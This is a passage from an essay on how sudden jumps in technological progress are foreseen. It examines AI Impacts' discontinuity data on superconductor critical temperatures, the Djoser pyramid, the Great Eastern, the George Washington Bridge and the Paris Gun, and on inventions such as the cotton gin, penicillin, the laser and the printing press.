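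Cohen and Anderson's argument was unsound because its first step was wrong. Physicists in Moscow had already examined the same reasoning in 1970, and by 1978 they had shown that many ordinary crystals are stable under conditions the argument ruled out. McMillan's limit was also wrong. In *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* (1975), Philip Allen and Robert Dynes found that for very strong attraction the critical temperature keeps growing with the square root of λ, and they called the limit spurious. According to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (Sadovskii, 2025), Cohen later accepted the criticism of his and Anderson's argument, but Anderson never did.

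So a careful reader had good reason to doubt the limit eleven years before anyone broke it. Yet Sadovskii describes a common belief in 1986 that the usual mechanism could not produce superconductivity above 30 to 40 K. Most of the evidence for this belief comes from later accounts, but Matthias had reached a similar figure from his own experience with alloys. He thought theorists had only led experimenters astray. In August 1971 he wrote in *The search for high-temperature superconductors* that 25 to 30 K was a realistic possibility and that superconductivity at room temperature was "pure science fiction".

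The limit also applied only to conventional superconductors, in which atomic vibrations pair the electrons. Something else probably pairs them in the copper oxides. *Bounds on Tc in the Eliashberg theory of Superconductivity. I* (2024) still gives 39 K as the highest critical temperature of a conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure. The 30 to 40 K limit was therefore quite a good forecast for the materials most people were studying, but not for the copper oxides that broke the record.

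Listening to the optimists would not have helped either. Ginzburg and the American physicist William Little had suggested in 1964 that a different mechanism might allow much higher temperatures, and Matthias complained of hundreds of papers on hot superconductors without one experimental success. In 1978 a Soviet team announced superconductivity at 90 K in copper chloride under pressure. The announcement brought lavish funding, but the effect became harder to find as the samples improved. It looked like another false alarm at the time, though the memoir suggests that the team may have detected a real superconductor, a trace of copper oxide in the bad samples.

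### Oxides before 1986

The record-breaking materials were ceramics containing oxygen, and physicists had known for years that some oxides superconduct. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reviewed the earlier cases in their 1987 Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*. Strontium titanate superconducts at 0.3 K, or up to 1.2 K with added niobium. Researchers found superconductivity at 13 K in an oxide of lithium and titanium in 1973, and in an oxide of barium, lead and bismuth in 1975.

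These temperatures were remarkable because the two later oxides had few mobile electrons, which by the BCS formula implied an unusually strong attraction between those electrons. This led groups in the United States and Japan to increase their work on the 1975 compound, which was also easy to make. But when they changed its composition to raise its transition temperature, it turned into an insulator. By 1985 the record for oxides had been 13 K for twelve years, ten degrees below the best alloy, so a separate plot of the oxides would also have been flat.

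Layered copper oxides, the family that broke the record, are a better candidate for an overlooked sign. Chemists in Bordeaux studied such compounds in 1973, as did a Soviet group in 1979, both for possible use as catalysts. In 1985 three French chemists reported that an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper conducted like a metal, but they measured it only down to −100 °C (173 K). A physicist who cooled these compounds with liquid helium might have found the new superconductors years earlier, but nothing indicated which of the many known oxides to try.

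Bednorz and Müller tried oxides of this kind because they expected certain metal ions, including copper, to distort the crystal around them and so bind electrons strongly to its vibrations. That idea led them to the right material, although most physicists now look for a different main explanation of its superconductivity. The flat trend in the record for alloys gave no sign that a jump was near, but it helped persuade Bednorz and Müller to try other materials. Bednorz said that a casual look at the graph would convince an outsider to give up on alloys, since nobody had raised their record after 1973.

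### From 35 K to 93 K

Bednorz and Müller began their search with nickel oxides in the late summer of 1983, and after two years they were wondering whether the material they were looking for existed. In late 1985 Bednorz found the French article. He made a series of samples in a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and then a long holiday kept him from measuring them until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had varied the recipe and raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K.

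Bednorz and Müller titled their first paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity" because they knew that many earlier claims had proved irreproducible. They still had to check that the material expelled magnetic fields, but the magnetometer they had requested in 1985, before the discovery, was not ready until September 1986. The first paper's evidence was fairly weak, since the resistance reached zero only at around 10 K (Europhysics News, 1988). Audiences were sceptical when Bednorz and Müller began giving talks that autumn, even though the two now had the magnetic results.

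The scepticism ended within weeks. On 28 November a Japanese newspaper reported that a group at the University of Tokyo had confirmed the finding. Paul Chu, at the University of Houston, also confirmed it and found that pressure raised the critical temperature to almost 50 K. Putting a smaller atom into the crystal also compresses it. Early in 1987 researchers replaced lanthanum with yttrium, which has smaller ions, and the critical temperature rose to about 93 K.

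| Sign | Who could see it | Lead time before the 93 K compound |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance drop at 35 K, January 1986 | Bednorz, Müller and a few colleagues | About a year |
| First paper in print, by October 1986 | Readers of a German physics journal | A few months |
| News of the Tokyo confirmation, 28 November 1986 | The public | Two or three months |

The modest first result was the only clear warning before the jump to 93 K, and it was evidence of further progress but not of how much or when. An observer in December 1986 who knew of the confirmed 35 K result and Chu's 50 K result could have expected new records soon. But no theory indicated how high the temperatures might go, and even in December 1987 Bednorz and Müller said nobody could predict where the rise would end.

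### Hydrides, where the calculation came first

The next big increases in critical temperature came from hydrides, compounds of hydrogen with another element, and this time theorists predicted them. Hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate quickly, which favours conventional superconductivity. Neil Ashcroft had therefore proposed looking for it in metallic hydrogen and later in hydrides, both of which need enormous pressure. Because physicists understand conventional pairing well, they can now calculate a critical temperature from a proposed crystal structure before anyone makes the material.

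| Compound | Predicted critical temperature | Measured critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide, H3S | About 200 K (2014) | 203 K (2015) |
| Lanthanum hydride, LaH10 | 270–290 K (2017) | 250–260 K (published 2019) |

The lanthanum prediction was for a pressure of about 200 gigapascals, or two million times atmospheric pressure. A group led by Russell Hemley made the compound in early 2018, according to the American Physical Society (2019). Hemley's group and a rival group under Mikhail Eremets then measured it at somewhat lower pressures. The prediction was between 4 and 16 per cent too high, which is a small error given that the material did not exist at the time of the prediction.

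Anyone who followed these calculations had the predicted compound, pressure and approximate temperature a year or two in advance. Nobody had any of those details before 1987. In *The quest for room-temperature superconductivity in hydrides*, Pickett and Eremets (2019) called earlier discoveries of superconductors largely serendipitous and attributed the discovery of the hydride superconductors to close collaboration between theorists and experimenters. The hydrides also finally disproved the idea that conventional pairing could not work above 30 or 40 K.

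Theorists have since used such calculations to estimate a new limit. Centro de Física de Materiales' *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?* describes a 2025 study that screened 100 million compounds and analysed some 20,000 metals in detail. Materials that vibrate quickly tended to have weak attraction between electrons, and the researchers put the practical maximum at around 100 to 120 K. This limit rests on far more evidence than the one from 1972, but it too covers only conventional superconductors, and the copper oxides already exceed it.

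### Thirty-three years at 133 K

The record jumped, and it also grew much faster after 1986. AI Impacts puts the rate at 0.41 K a year before the change and 5.7 K a year after it. The second figure averages a short burst of growth with a long pause, and its data run to 2015 and include a hydride under extreme pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose by 98 K between 1986 and 1993, or 14 K a year, and then stopped rising.

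Nothing in the graph for 1993 showed that the burst was over. A forecaster who extended the previous seven years would have expected a superconductor that worked at 20 °C (293 K) in about 2004. In 2006, after the rise had stopped, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* still calculated that a room-temperature superconductor would arrive in 2010 if critical temperatures followed the growth seen in copper oxides. Nobody had confirmed one by late November 2026, according to Naru News' *What is superconductivity*.

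In March 2026, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) reported superconductivity at 151 K, a new record for ordinary pressure, in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They used the same mercury compound that had set the previous record in 1993. Physicists had known since 1994 that it superconducts at up to 164 K under pressure, but not whether it could keep some of that gain after the pressure was released. The team squeezed tiny crystals to between 10 and 30 gigapascals, cooled them to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* explains that the atoms have no time to relax fully, and that the small defects left behind seem to hold the material in its improved state.

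That state is fragile. One sample's improved critical temperature fell only slightly over at least three days at 77 K, but another's fell from 147 to 143 K after the team warmed it to room temperature. Deng and colleagues saw signs of superconductivity at 172 K in a single sample but could not reproduce them.

If the record critical temperature had kept rising by 5.7 K a year from 1993, it would have reached about 321 K (48°C) by 2026. Instead it rose by 18 K in those 33 years, or about 0.55 K a year, only slightly faster than before the copper oxides were discovered.

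## Giant structures: a pyramid, a ship, a bridge and a gun

Four of the ten jumps on AI Impacts' list happened mainly because someone decided to build on a far larger scale. The 93 K superconductor was different, because in 1980 nobody knew which ceramic to make, and money alone would not have been enough. The four jumps in scale look just as abrupt in the record, but builders usually need plans, budgets and building sites, which people can see before the jump appears.

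### The Pyramid of Djoser

In the data Grace used, the height of the world's tallest structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years. Around 2650 BC, the Egyptians built a stepped pyramid 62.5 metres high for King Djoser. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the pyramid about 9,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

The 13-metre record belongs to the Anu Ziggurat, a temple platform in the Sumerian city of Uruk. The World Economic Forum (2019) dates it to nearly 4,000 years after the Tower of Jericho, built around 8000 BC. Grace noticed that the temple on top of the platform looks about as tall as the platform, so the true record may have been nearer 26 metres. In that case the pyramid was roughly 2,400 years early, still a very large jump.

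The Egyptians already built flat-topped mud-brick tombs called mastabas. Djoser's architect, Imhotep, copied these older forms in stone, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara*. He went through several mastaba plans before he stacked six mastaba-like levels, and his builders laid the stones at an inward slope so that the weight would not break the monument apart. People living nearby could have watched the pyramid outgrow every earlier building, but they could not have predicted this from the heights of those buildings.

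Within about a century, four more pyramids raised the height record to 146.5 metres. The first taller structure was Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, which exceeded that record by less than 20 per cent. If the record had kept rising at the pyramids' pace, it would have passed 3 kilometres by then.

### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern*, which Brunel launched on the Thames in January 1858, was 211 metres long and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Three years before, the largest ship had been the liner *Persia*, which was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

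Iron made a ship as large as the *Great Eastern* possible. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) describes how wooden hulls were reaching their limit. The wooden frigate *Mersey* was only about half as long as the *Great Eastern*, and the strain of its length opened its seams. But iron hulls were already in use before 1858, on Brunel's *Great Britain*, launched in 1843, and on the *Persia*.

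Brunel's new idea for the *Great Eastern* was to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. There was never enough traffic on that route, so the owners ran the ship across the Atlantic instead. They expected its first American venture to bring in $700,000, but it made $120,000, while interest alone cost them $5,000 a day. When the ship later hit a rock, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere suggested that the ship might prove that one person who explores or ignores economic incentives can cause a fairly large jump.

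The *Great Eastern* was highly visible before its launch. The company ordered it in 1853, and its hull took almost four years to build beside the river in London. Brunel's earlier ships were also a better guide to its size than the record for ships in general. Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists his *Great Western* of 1838 at 1,340 gross tons and his *Great Britain*, completed in 1845, at 3,270. At that rate of growth, he would have reached the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915 gross tons around 1859, so the ship was roughly on schedule for him, though exceptionally large by everyone else's standards. However, two ships make a very weak trend, and it is easy to pick them out in hindsight.

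### A ship-size curve that reached infinity in 1869

AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships. It used an old measure of cargo capacity, also in tons, that shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width. On that measure, the largest warship grew from 1,883 tons in 1701 to 3,759 in 1852, or about 0.46 per cent a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. At the old rate, warships would have taken another 395 years to reach that size. The *Great Eastern* reached it after six, about 390 years early. AI Impacts fitted its trend to more of the data and found that the ship was 416 years early, or 407 years early by weight.

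These figures assume that ships grew by a steady percentage, but their growth was speeding up. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted the warships well:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. On this curve each doubling in size takes an eighth as long as the one before. To check the fit, one can plot 1 ÷ tonnage³, which should fall in a straight line and reach zero at the date when the curve goes to infinity. The last column of the table gives this quantity, multiplied by 100 billion to make it readable.

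| Year | Warship | Tonnage | 100 billion ÷ tonnage³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | *Royal Sovereign* | 1,883 | 15.0 |
| 1756 | *Royal George* | 2,047 | 11.7 |
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 6.2 |
| 1839 | *Queen* | 3,104 | 3.3 |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 1.9 |
| 1860 | *Warrior* | 6,039 | 0.5 |

A straight line through the values for 1701 and 1804 reaches zero in 1876. Using the 1839 value instead of the 1804 one moves that date to 1879, and using the 1852 value moves it to 1874. AI Impacts' fit gives about 1869. That curve predicts ships of any size by then, so the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, could be at most 11 years early. It was that early in tonnage and, on a slightly different curve, about 13 years early in weight.

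The *Great Eastern* was therefore 400 years early if tonnage grew by a steady percentage, but only about a decade early if it followed a hyperbola. Yet the two curves give almost the same forecast for 1858. Starting from the *Duke of Wellington* in 1852, steady percentage growth leads to about 3,900 tons, and a hyperbola through the 1701 and 1852 values leads to about 4,200. Both are less than a fifth of the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage, so someone who had noticed the acceleration would have been just as surprised by the ship. The jump looks small against the hyperbola only because the curve had so few years left. For the same reason, AI Impacts did not think the absence of jumps from its hyperbola in the last years before 1869 meant much.

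The growth then stopped, and in 1889 the liner *City of Paris* was still only a little over half the size of the *Great Eastern* in gross tons. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and none had a greater gross tonnage until 1901. Extrapolating steady exponential growth had given a date in the 2270s for the next ship of that size, and extrapolating the hyperbola had given 1869. The exponential was therefore wrong by more than 350 years and the hyperbola by about 30. The acceleration was real, and a forecaster who ignored it would have done much worse, but the date at which the hyperbola became infinite was meaningless as a forecast.

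Fermi forecast the layer at which his pile would become critical by extending a falling line to zero, and theory gave that zero a physical meaning. The hyperbola for ships reaches infinity in 1869. No theory of shipbuilding allows an infinite ship, so the trend had to fail before then, but the earlier data didn't show when.

Grace was puzzled that someone built such an absurdly large ship, without needing to, so close to the date when the trend implied ships of unlimited size. She wondered whether Brunel knew of the trend, or whether the same forces led all shipbuilders to follow it until they hit some constraint. For the *Great Eastern*, the constraints may have been passenger traffic and dry docks, which had not grown to match the ship. But navies and passenger lines wanted large ships for different reasons, so the timing may be a coincidence.

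### The George Washington Bridge

The builders of the George Washington Bridge, whose main span of 1,067 metres crosses the Hudson, had new engineering as well as a lot of money.

Suspension bridges of the time usually had deep, stiff decks to stop them from bending under traffic. The French engineer Navier had observed in 1823 that a longer and heavier span needs less stiffening, because its own weight holds it steady. Othmar Ammann relied on this idea when he designed the Hudson bridge, according to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*. The usual ratio of deck depth to span was 1 to 60, which would have meant a deck about 18 metres deep. Ammann used a ratio of about 1 to 350, or 3 metres. The theory was largely untested, and his colleague Leon Moisseiff did not fully trust the new calculations, so he checked those for the towers on a large model. Better steel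 wire also helped, but the article describes it as three times stronger than earlier wire in one place and ten per cent stronger in another, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

The demand for the bridge came from cars. Traffic studies in the 1920s correctly forecast that eight million vehicles a year would use it when it opened. The legislatures of New York and New Jersey backed the project, which was expected to cost $55 million, much of it for land. Tolls later repaid the debt.

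The planning was public for years:

| Date | Public sign |
|---|---|
| 19th century | Many designs for a Hudson bridge at New York |
| 1921 | The Port of New York Authority begins work |
| 1924 | Ammann designs the bridge and publishes a paper on the crossing |
| February 1926 | The Authority's bridge engineer publishes a tentative report |
| September 1927 | Construction begins |
| 1931 | The bridge opens |

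The record of earlier spans did not suggest such a bridge, but someone who read Ammann's work in 1924 had seven years' notice. A design alone was still weak evidence, because engineers had been proposing bridges over the Hudson there for decades and none had been built. The 1920s plan was more credible because it had a public authority behind it, a traffic forecast and, later, funding.

Unlike the *Great Eastern*, the bridge had a successor, the Golden Gate Bridge, which took the record in 1937 with a span of 1,280 metres.

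### The Paris Gun and the altitude record

From March 1918 the German army shelled Paris with a gun about 120 kilometres away. Its shells rose to 42.3 kilometres according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), or 40 kilometres according to Darling's *Paris Gun*. AI Impacts calculated that this raised the record height for a man-made object by the equivalent of 227 years of progress at the previous rate.

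AI Impacts' work doesn't make clear what record the gun broke. Grace said that another German gun had set the earlier record, of about one mile. But the altitude page lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres, or four and a half miles, in 1803.

The one-mile figure probably comes from "Max", a German naval gun of 1914. Without air resistance, a shell's greatest height would be its range × the tangent of the firing angle ÷ 4. On a railway carriage, Max could fire at no more than 18.5 degrees and had a range of about 22 kilometres, so its shells would have reached a little over a mile by this formula. But in a fixed emplacement it could fire much more steeply, to a range of 47.5 kilometres, and the same formula gives a height of 12 to 17 kilometres.

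Weather balloons had gone higher still. Meteorologists sent up small hydrogen balloons with recording instruments, which came down by parachute. Ford Carpenter of the US Weather Bureau was present for a series of these flights from an island off California in 1913, and his *The Aviator and the Weather Bureau* (1917) gives the highest as 32,643 metres, on 30 July. *Twenty-Three Miles High* (King Country Chronicle, 1914) reported that a balloon from Pavia, in Italy, had reached 37,000 metres, and another newspaper item, *Explorers of the Air*, gave almost the same height. The California figure is better evidence because it comes from a meteorologist who was there, and people still doubted some of the highest balloon claims in the 1930s.

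These balloons belong in the record because AI Impacts counted any object that people sent up, even debris from an accidental gunpowder explosion in 1280. The altitude record before the Paris Gun was therefore at least 32.6 kilometres and perhaps 37. If it was 32.6 kilometres, the gun was about 37 years ahead of a linear trend from the balloon of 1803 and 14 years ahead of an exponential trend. If it was 37 kilometres, the gun was about 16 years ahead of the linear trend and 5 years ahead of the exponential one. It was therefore a moderate jump at most and should not be on the list of large ones. AI Impacts had recognised that records it missed between 1893 and 1918 might rule out a large jump, but thought this fairly unlikely.

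Even among guns alone, the advance was remarkable, since the shells went at least twice as high as Max's. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time but not worth building. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrel quickly and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. These faults mattered less to the German army, which wanted to frighten Parisians.

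The public had no warning of this gun. When the first shells landed, Parisians heard neither an aeroplane nor a gun and thought a high-flying Zeppelin was bombing them. The nearest thing to a warning was Max, a German gun that could hit Dunkirk from almost 50 kilometres away in 1917, but Paris was more than twice that distance from the German guns.

### Jumps in spending and jumps in technology

AI Impacts chose the length of a bridge's span as a metric in order to measure technology rather than wealth. A rich city can pay for a bridge with more spans more easily than it can make each span longer. Height and ship size depend more on spending. Within the limits of the materials, a buyer can often get a ship larger than any other without any new discovery.

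This may be why sizes jump so often. Counting doubtful cases, trends in the size of some object had more than five jumps each in Grace's survey, compared with about two for the average trend. She also found more jumps in secondary features of a product than in how well it did its main job. The *Great Eastern* set a record for size but was a step backwards in profitability, which was what its owners needed.

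Spending and technology are hard to separate completely. Without iron, Brunel's investors could not have bought a 211-metre ship that held together, and Ammann's thin deck reduced the steel the bridge needed. One useful test is whether other builders soon follow. The Golden Gate Bridge suggests that long spans had become practical for cities with enough traffic, while no shipowner built a longer ship than Brunel's for four decades.

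A jump that depends on heavy spending is easier to see coming. Bednorz and Müller could make their samples in a day, but a giant ship or bridge needs contracts, land, workers and years of construction. From these signs, an observer can estimate the likely size of the jump and often its rough date.

The advantage disappears if the builder can hide the work, as Germany did with the Paris Gun and the United States did with the far more expensive atomic bomb. Even a public project gives notice only once someone has proposed it. The *Great Eastern* had no order, hull or budget in 1850, less than eight years before its launch.

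## Famous inventions that left no clear jump in the record

The *Great Eastern* was a large jump but a commercial failure. By contrast, the cotton gin, penicillin, the laser and the printing press are famous as revolutionary inventions, but none is on AI Impacts' list of ten large, clear jumps. Its survey also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in chess programs or image recognition. A forecaster who watched only for jumps in a headline metric could have missed all of these advances.

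### The cotton gin

For centuries, people cleaned cotton by pinching the fibres off the seeds between rollers. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin that used wire teeth on a turning cylinder to pull the fibres through a metal grate. The gin is usually credited with transforming American farming. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* puts US cotton exports at less than 150,000 pounds before the gin and more than 18 million pounds by about 1800.

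The cotton gin's own performance rose less dramatically. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* collected claims about how much cotton one person could clean in a day. An improved 1795 version of Whitney's gin was 23 years ahead of the trend. The original came two years earlier and cleaned somewhat less, so it was at most 25 years ahead, or about 13 if it accounted for half of the improvement.

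The data on the cotton gin are poor because most of the claims are second- or third-hand. Whitney estimated that two people with his new gin could clean 2,500 pounds of cotton a day, as much as a hundred people with foot-powered roller gins. AI Impacts treated this figure as an exaggeration because it works out to 1,250 pounds per person per day, while estimates from slightly later are below 400.

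The jump was modest because gins already seemed to be improving quickly. In the same data, the foot gin of 1747 and Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin of 1788 each came more than a thousand years early. Both jumps may be due to gaps in the records. But if the figures are roughly right, output per person grew by about 0.05 per cent a year before 1747 and about 4 per cent afterwards. A gin that tripled output would have equalled about 2,200 years of progress at the first rate and 28 at the second.

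Pounds per person also doesn't fully measure what a planter gained. Eve's gin was expensive and needed water or wind power and a reinforced building. Whitney's gin damaged the fibres, but it could clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but had been very hard to process. Planters rushed to buy copies, yet some farms still used foot gins in the 1860s, so the new machine cannot have been far better for everyone.

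US cotton production was already rising fast before the cotton gin was invented in 1793, and it continued on a similar path afterward. The production figures start only in 1790, but export figures from earlier years fit the same curve, although the 1790 export figure is oddly low. Comparing one year before the gin with one year after it attributes all the growth in between to the gin. The smooth curve does not prove that the gin made little difference, though, because the extra cotton had to be cleaned, and growth might have stalled without a better machine.

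The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book was AI Impacts' main source, saw continuity in the history of cotton and the gin, but also described Whitney's machine as unexpected and unprecedented. Both descriptions can be true. The machine was only a couple of decades ahead of the trend in output, even though nobody could have foreseen its wire teeth by studying rollers.

By most accounts, the cotton gin had enormous social effects. The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* links the cotton boom that followed to a massive increase in slavery and to the expulsion of Native American tribes from their land. It is less certain how much of this was due to the gin. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a poster for a 2026 historians' meeting, points out that very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself.

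### Penicillin

In *Penicillin and syphilis*, Grace (2015) asked whether penicillin broke with the normal course of research or was an excellent discovery only slightly better than the one before it. Syphilis was a good test because treating it was one of the drug's most important early uses.

US deaths from syphilis fell rapidly around the 1940s. But AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found that the largest jump ahead of the trend equaled only five years of progress at the previous rate and came in about 1940. In June 1942, there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign of education, testing and clinics that began in 1938 may explain some of the early fall.

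The evidence from reported cases is weaker. The United States began tracking cases only in 1941, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Syphilis Cases in the U.S. Are the Highest Since 1950*, which leaves three years of data before mass production of the drug. Reported cases rose in 1943, so only deaths were clearly falling before mass production. The largest step in the case figures, in 1944, equaled four years of progress.

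Doctors also had an effective treatment for syphilis before penicillin. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug introduced in 1910, replaced mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have cured any. Doctors later combined arsenic drugs with bismuth. The table compares this combination with penicillin, mostly using figures that AI Impacts took from a 1962 medical review.

| | Arsenic and bismuth | Penicillin |
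|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | About a year | About eight days |
| Success rate when completed | Over 90% | 80–85% |
| Patients who received a full dose | Perhaps a quarter | Nearly all |
| Implied share of all patients cured | About 23% | About 80% |

The last row multiplies the two above it. It is only a rough guide, because the success rates may not measure quite the same thing and one American rate for penicillin dropped from 85 to 60 per cent after May 1944. Still, penicillin probably cured about three times as large a share of the people who started treatment, mainly because it was quick and tolerable enough for them to finish. AI Impacts had no yearly series for that share, so we don't know whether it jumped.

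Penicillin also treats infections other than syphilis. The first patient to receive American-made penicillin had a streptococcal blood infection, and the survey did not test for a jump in survival from such infections.

### The laser

The laser would probably be on the list of large jumps if physicists had not invented a much less famous light source 17 years earlier. The metric is light intensity, the power that falls on each square centimetre. By the mid-1930s, the brightest artificial sources that AI Impacts found for *Historic trends in light intensity* were mercury arc lamps, which pass a current through gas in a glass tube.

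In 1943, scientists on the American atomic bomb project needed very bright flashes to photograph test implosions. They surrounded a high explosive with argon gas, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 K, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 K for earlier lamps and flashes. A glowing surface's power output grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so a surface five times as hot is 625 times as bright. This is only a rough guide to the improvement, because arc lamps do not shine by heat alone. AI Impacts calculated that the argon flash came about 1,000 years early, but Grace did not judge the jump robust.

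The first laser worked in May 1960. It used a new principle, in which a material stores energy and releases it in an orderly way to amplify light, yet it came less than ten years ahead of the trend. This result depends on the rule that two surprising points in a row mark a faster trend. AI Impacts treated the arc lamp of 1936 and the argon flash of 1943 as two such points, so it compared the laser with a steep trend that started from two lamps only seven years apart. If the argon flash had been missing from the data, the laser would have shown the jump of roughly 1,000 years that was instead attributed to the flash.

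The highest light intensity grew much faster after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, estimated that it doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and every six months for over fifteen years after the laser. The older AI Impacts page gives a doubling time of four months for the later period, which would mean 45 doublings in fifteen years instead of 30.

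By a rough calculation, a doubling every six months is the more plausible rate. A surface at 25,000 K gives off about 2 million watts per square centimetre (W/cm²). If the first lasers were about that intense, 30 doublings would lead to about 2 × 10¹⁵ W/cm² and 45 doublings to about 8 × 10¹⁹ W/cm². Mourou's Nobel lecture, *Extreme Light Physics and Application* (2018), puts the limit for lasers of reasonable size before 1985 at about 10¹⁴ W/cm², so even six months may be slightly too fast.

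Laser intensity also did not grow steadily. By the mid-1960s engineers could compress a laser's energy into pulses lasting trillionths of a second, according to Physics Today's *Half of Nobel Prize in Physics honors the inventors of chirped pulse* (2018), but progress reached a plateau because light that was too intense destroyed the material that amplified it. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Mourou avoided this damage by stretching each pulse out in time, which made it weaker, then amplifying it and compressing it again. The first version raised peak power a hundredfold, and the technique eventually made tabletop lasers 100,000 to a million times more intense.

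Even this does not appear as a jump in AI Impacts' data. Over the five decades after 1960, intensity doubled about once a year on average. At that rate, a hundredfold gain equals less than seven years of progress, even before subtracting the years spent on the plateau. A large advance can easily look like ordinary progress when a metric improves this fast. If the metric doubles every six months, for example, an advance has to beat the trend by 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million, to count as a ten-year jump.

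Physicists could have foreseen the laser's power much earlier. Einstein proposed the basic mechanism in 1917, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought the device could have come as early as 1930. Before it worked, Townes expected to "at least get a lot of power", and simple calculations supported him. But few people were asking for intense light. A leading journal rejected the first report of a working laser, and people called the device a solution in search of a problem. Within 18 months, surgeons had used one successfully on an eye.

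### Obscure advances as early signs

While researching candidates for the survey, Korzekwa was often surprised that earlier, lesser-known progress had been fast enough to eliminate or greatly reduce the apparent jump. These advances often followed long stagnation. The foot gin came 46 years before Whitney's cotton gin, salvarsan 33 years before doctors first treated syphilis with penicillin, and the argon flash 17 years before the laser. Someone who noticed sudden progress in a stagnant field might therefore have had decades of notice that more was possible.

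A burst of obscure progress would have been only a vague warning of a famous invention. Nobody could have worked out from the argon flash how a laser would work, or from salvarsan that penicillin would come from a mould. Korzekwa also suggested that a general acceleration in technology between 1700 and 2000 might explain the pattern, since almost any invention from that period came after unusually fast progress. He considered the pattern less robust than some of the others he described, and he started from inventions that people already thought important. Nobody has counted how many bursts of obscure progress led to nothing famous, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

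### The printing press

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* dates the printing press to 1492 in its summary but to about 1439 in its main text. The later date is wrong, because Gutenberg printed his Bible between 1450 and 1454 (World Economic Forum, 2024).

AI Impacts measured the effect on output using historians' estimates of how many books western Europe had produced in the previous hundred years. The estimates are spaced a century apart up to 1500 and fifty years apart after that. Five of them are more than ten years ahead of the trend.

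| Year of estimate | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|
| 900 | 161 |
| 1200 | 134 |
| 1300 | 23 |
| 1500 | 180 |
| 1550 | 138 |

The estimate for 1500 is the furthest ahead of the fitted curve, but the one for 900, more than five centuries before Gutenberg, is almost as far ahead. With data this sparse, an estimate can easily be a century ahead by chance. The figure for 1500 also combines about fifty years of hand-copying with about fifty years of printing, which would blur any sudden change.

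The change in growth rate is clearer, although the estimates for hand-copied books are shaky. Book production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards. Annual growth rose from about 0.7 to 1.6 per cent, so each year brought about 2.4 years of progress at the old rate, which is far too little to count as a jump. But over the three centuries after 1500, the new rate multiplied production by about 126, while the old rate would have multiplied it by about 7.

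Book production also grew for different reasons before and after the press. Universities, monasteries and the growth of towns explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in medieval book production. After the press, cheaper books encouraged more people to learn to read, and more readers made printing cheaper still. A forecaster in 1430 who understood exactly why book production was growing would still have been wrong about its growth over the next three centuries.

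Book prices are harder to interpret. They fell sharply after the printing press, but the economist Gregory Clark found only 32 English price quotes from before 1450, for manuscripts of varying size and quality. Those quotes suggest a similar fall around 1350, perhaps because paper had replaced parchment. The press looks like a jump compared with prices after that earlier fall, but over the whole period it looks like the second step in a long decline.

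The cost of making a copy fell much more. In 1483 a press in Florence charged three florins for each section of a translation of Plato and produced 1,025 copies. A scribe might have charged one florin per section for a single copy. Printing was therefore about 340 times cheaper per copy if the printer could sell the whole run, but the scribe was cheaper for fewer than three copies. This may partly explain why the wider effects took so long. By one measure, English productivity in bookmaking rose only twentyfold in the first 200 years of printing.

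AI Impacts wanted to track a measure such as pages produced per worker per hour, but it found no data from before the press. That measure might well have jumped. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* credits printing with helping to bring about the Reformation and the scientific method. As with the share of syphilis patients cured, nobody had been tracking the quantity that mattered most, so a smooth graph of something else is weak evidence that an invention will have little effect.

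### Jumps that the robustness test leaves out

Nuño Sempere, who made a separate survey of technologies, objected that AI Impacts' count relies too heavily on the word "robust". Sempere thought this requirement excluded jumps that probably happened but left little or ambiguous data, and was struck that the fall in book prices after the printing press did not qualify.

This is a fair criticism of how people might use the list. AI Impacts judged only 20 of the 88 jumps it calculated to be robust, and some of the others are probably real. But dropping the robustness test would also include the 161-year jump in book production in the year 900 and two separate thousand-year jumps in cotton gins, which may only reflect lost records.

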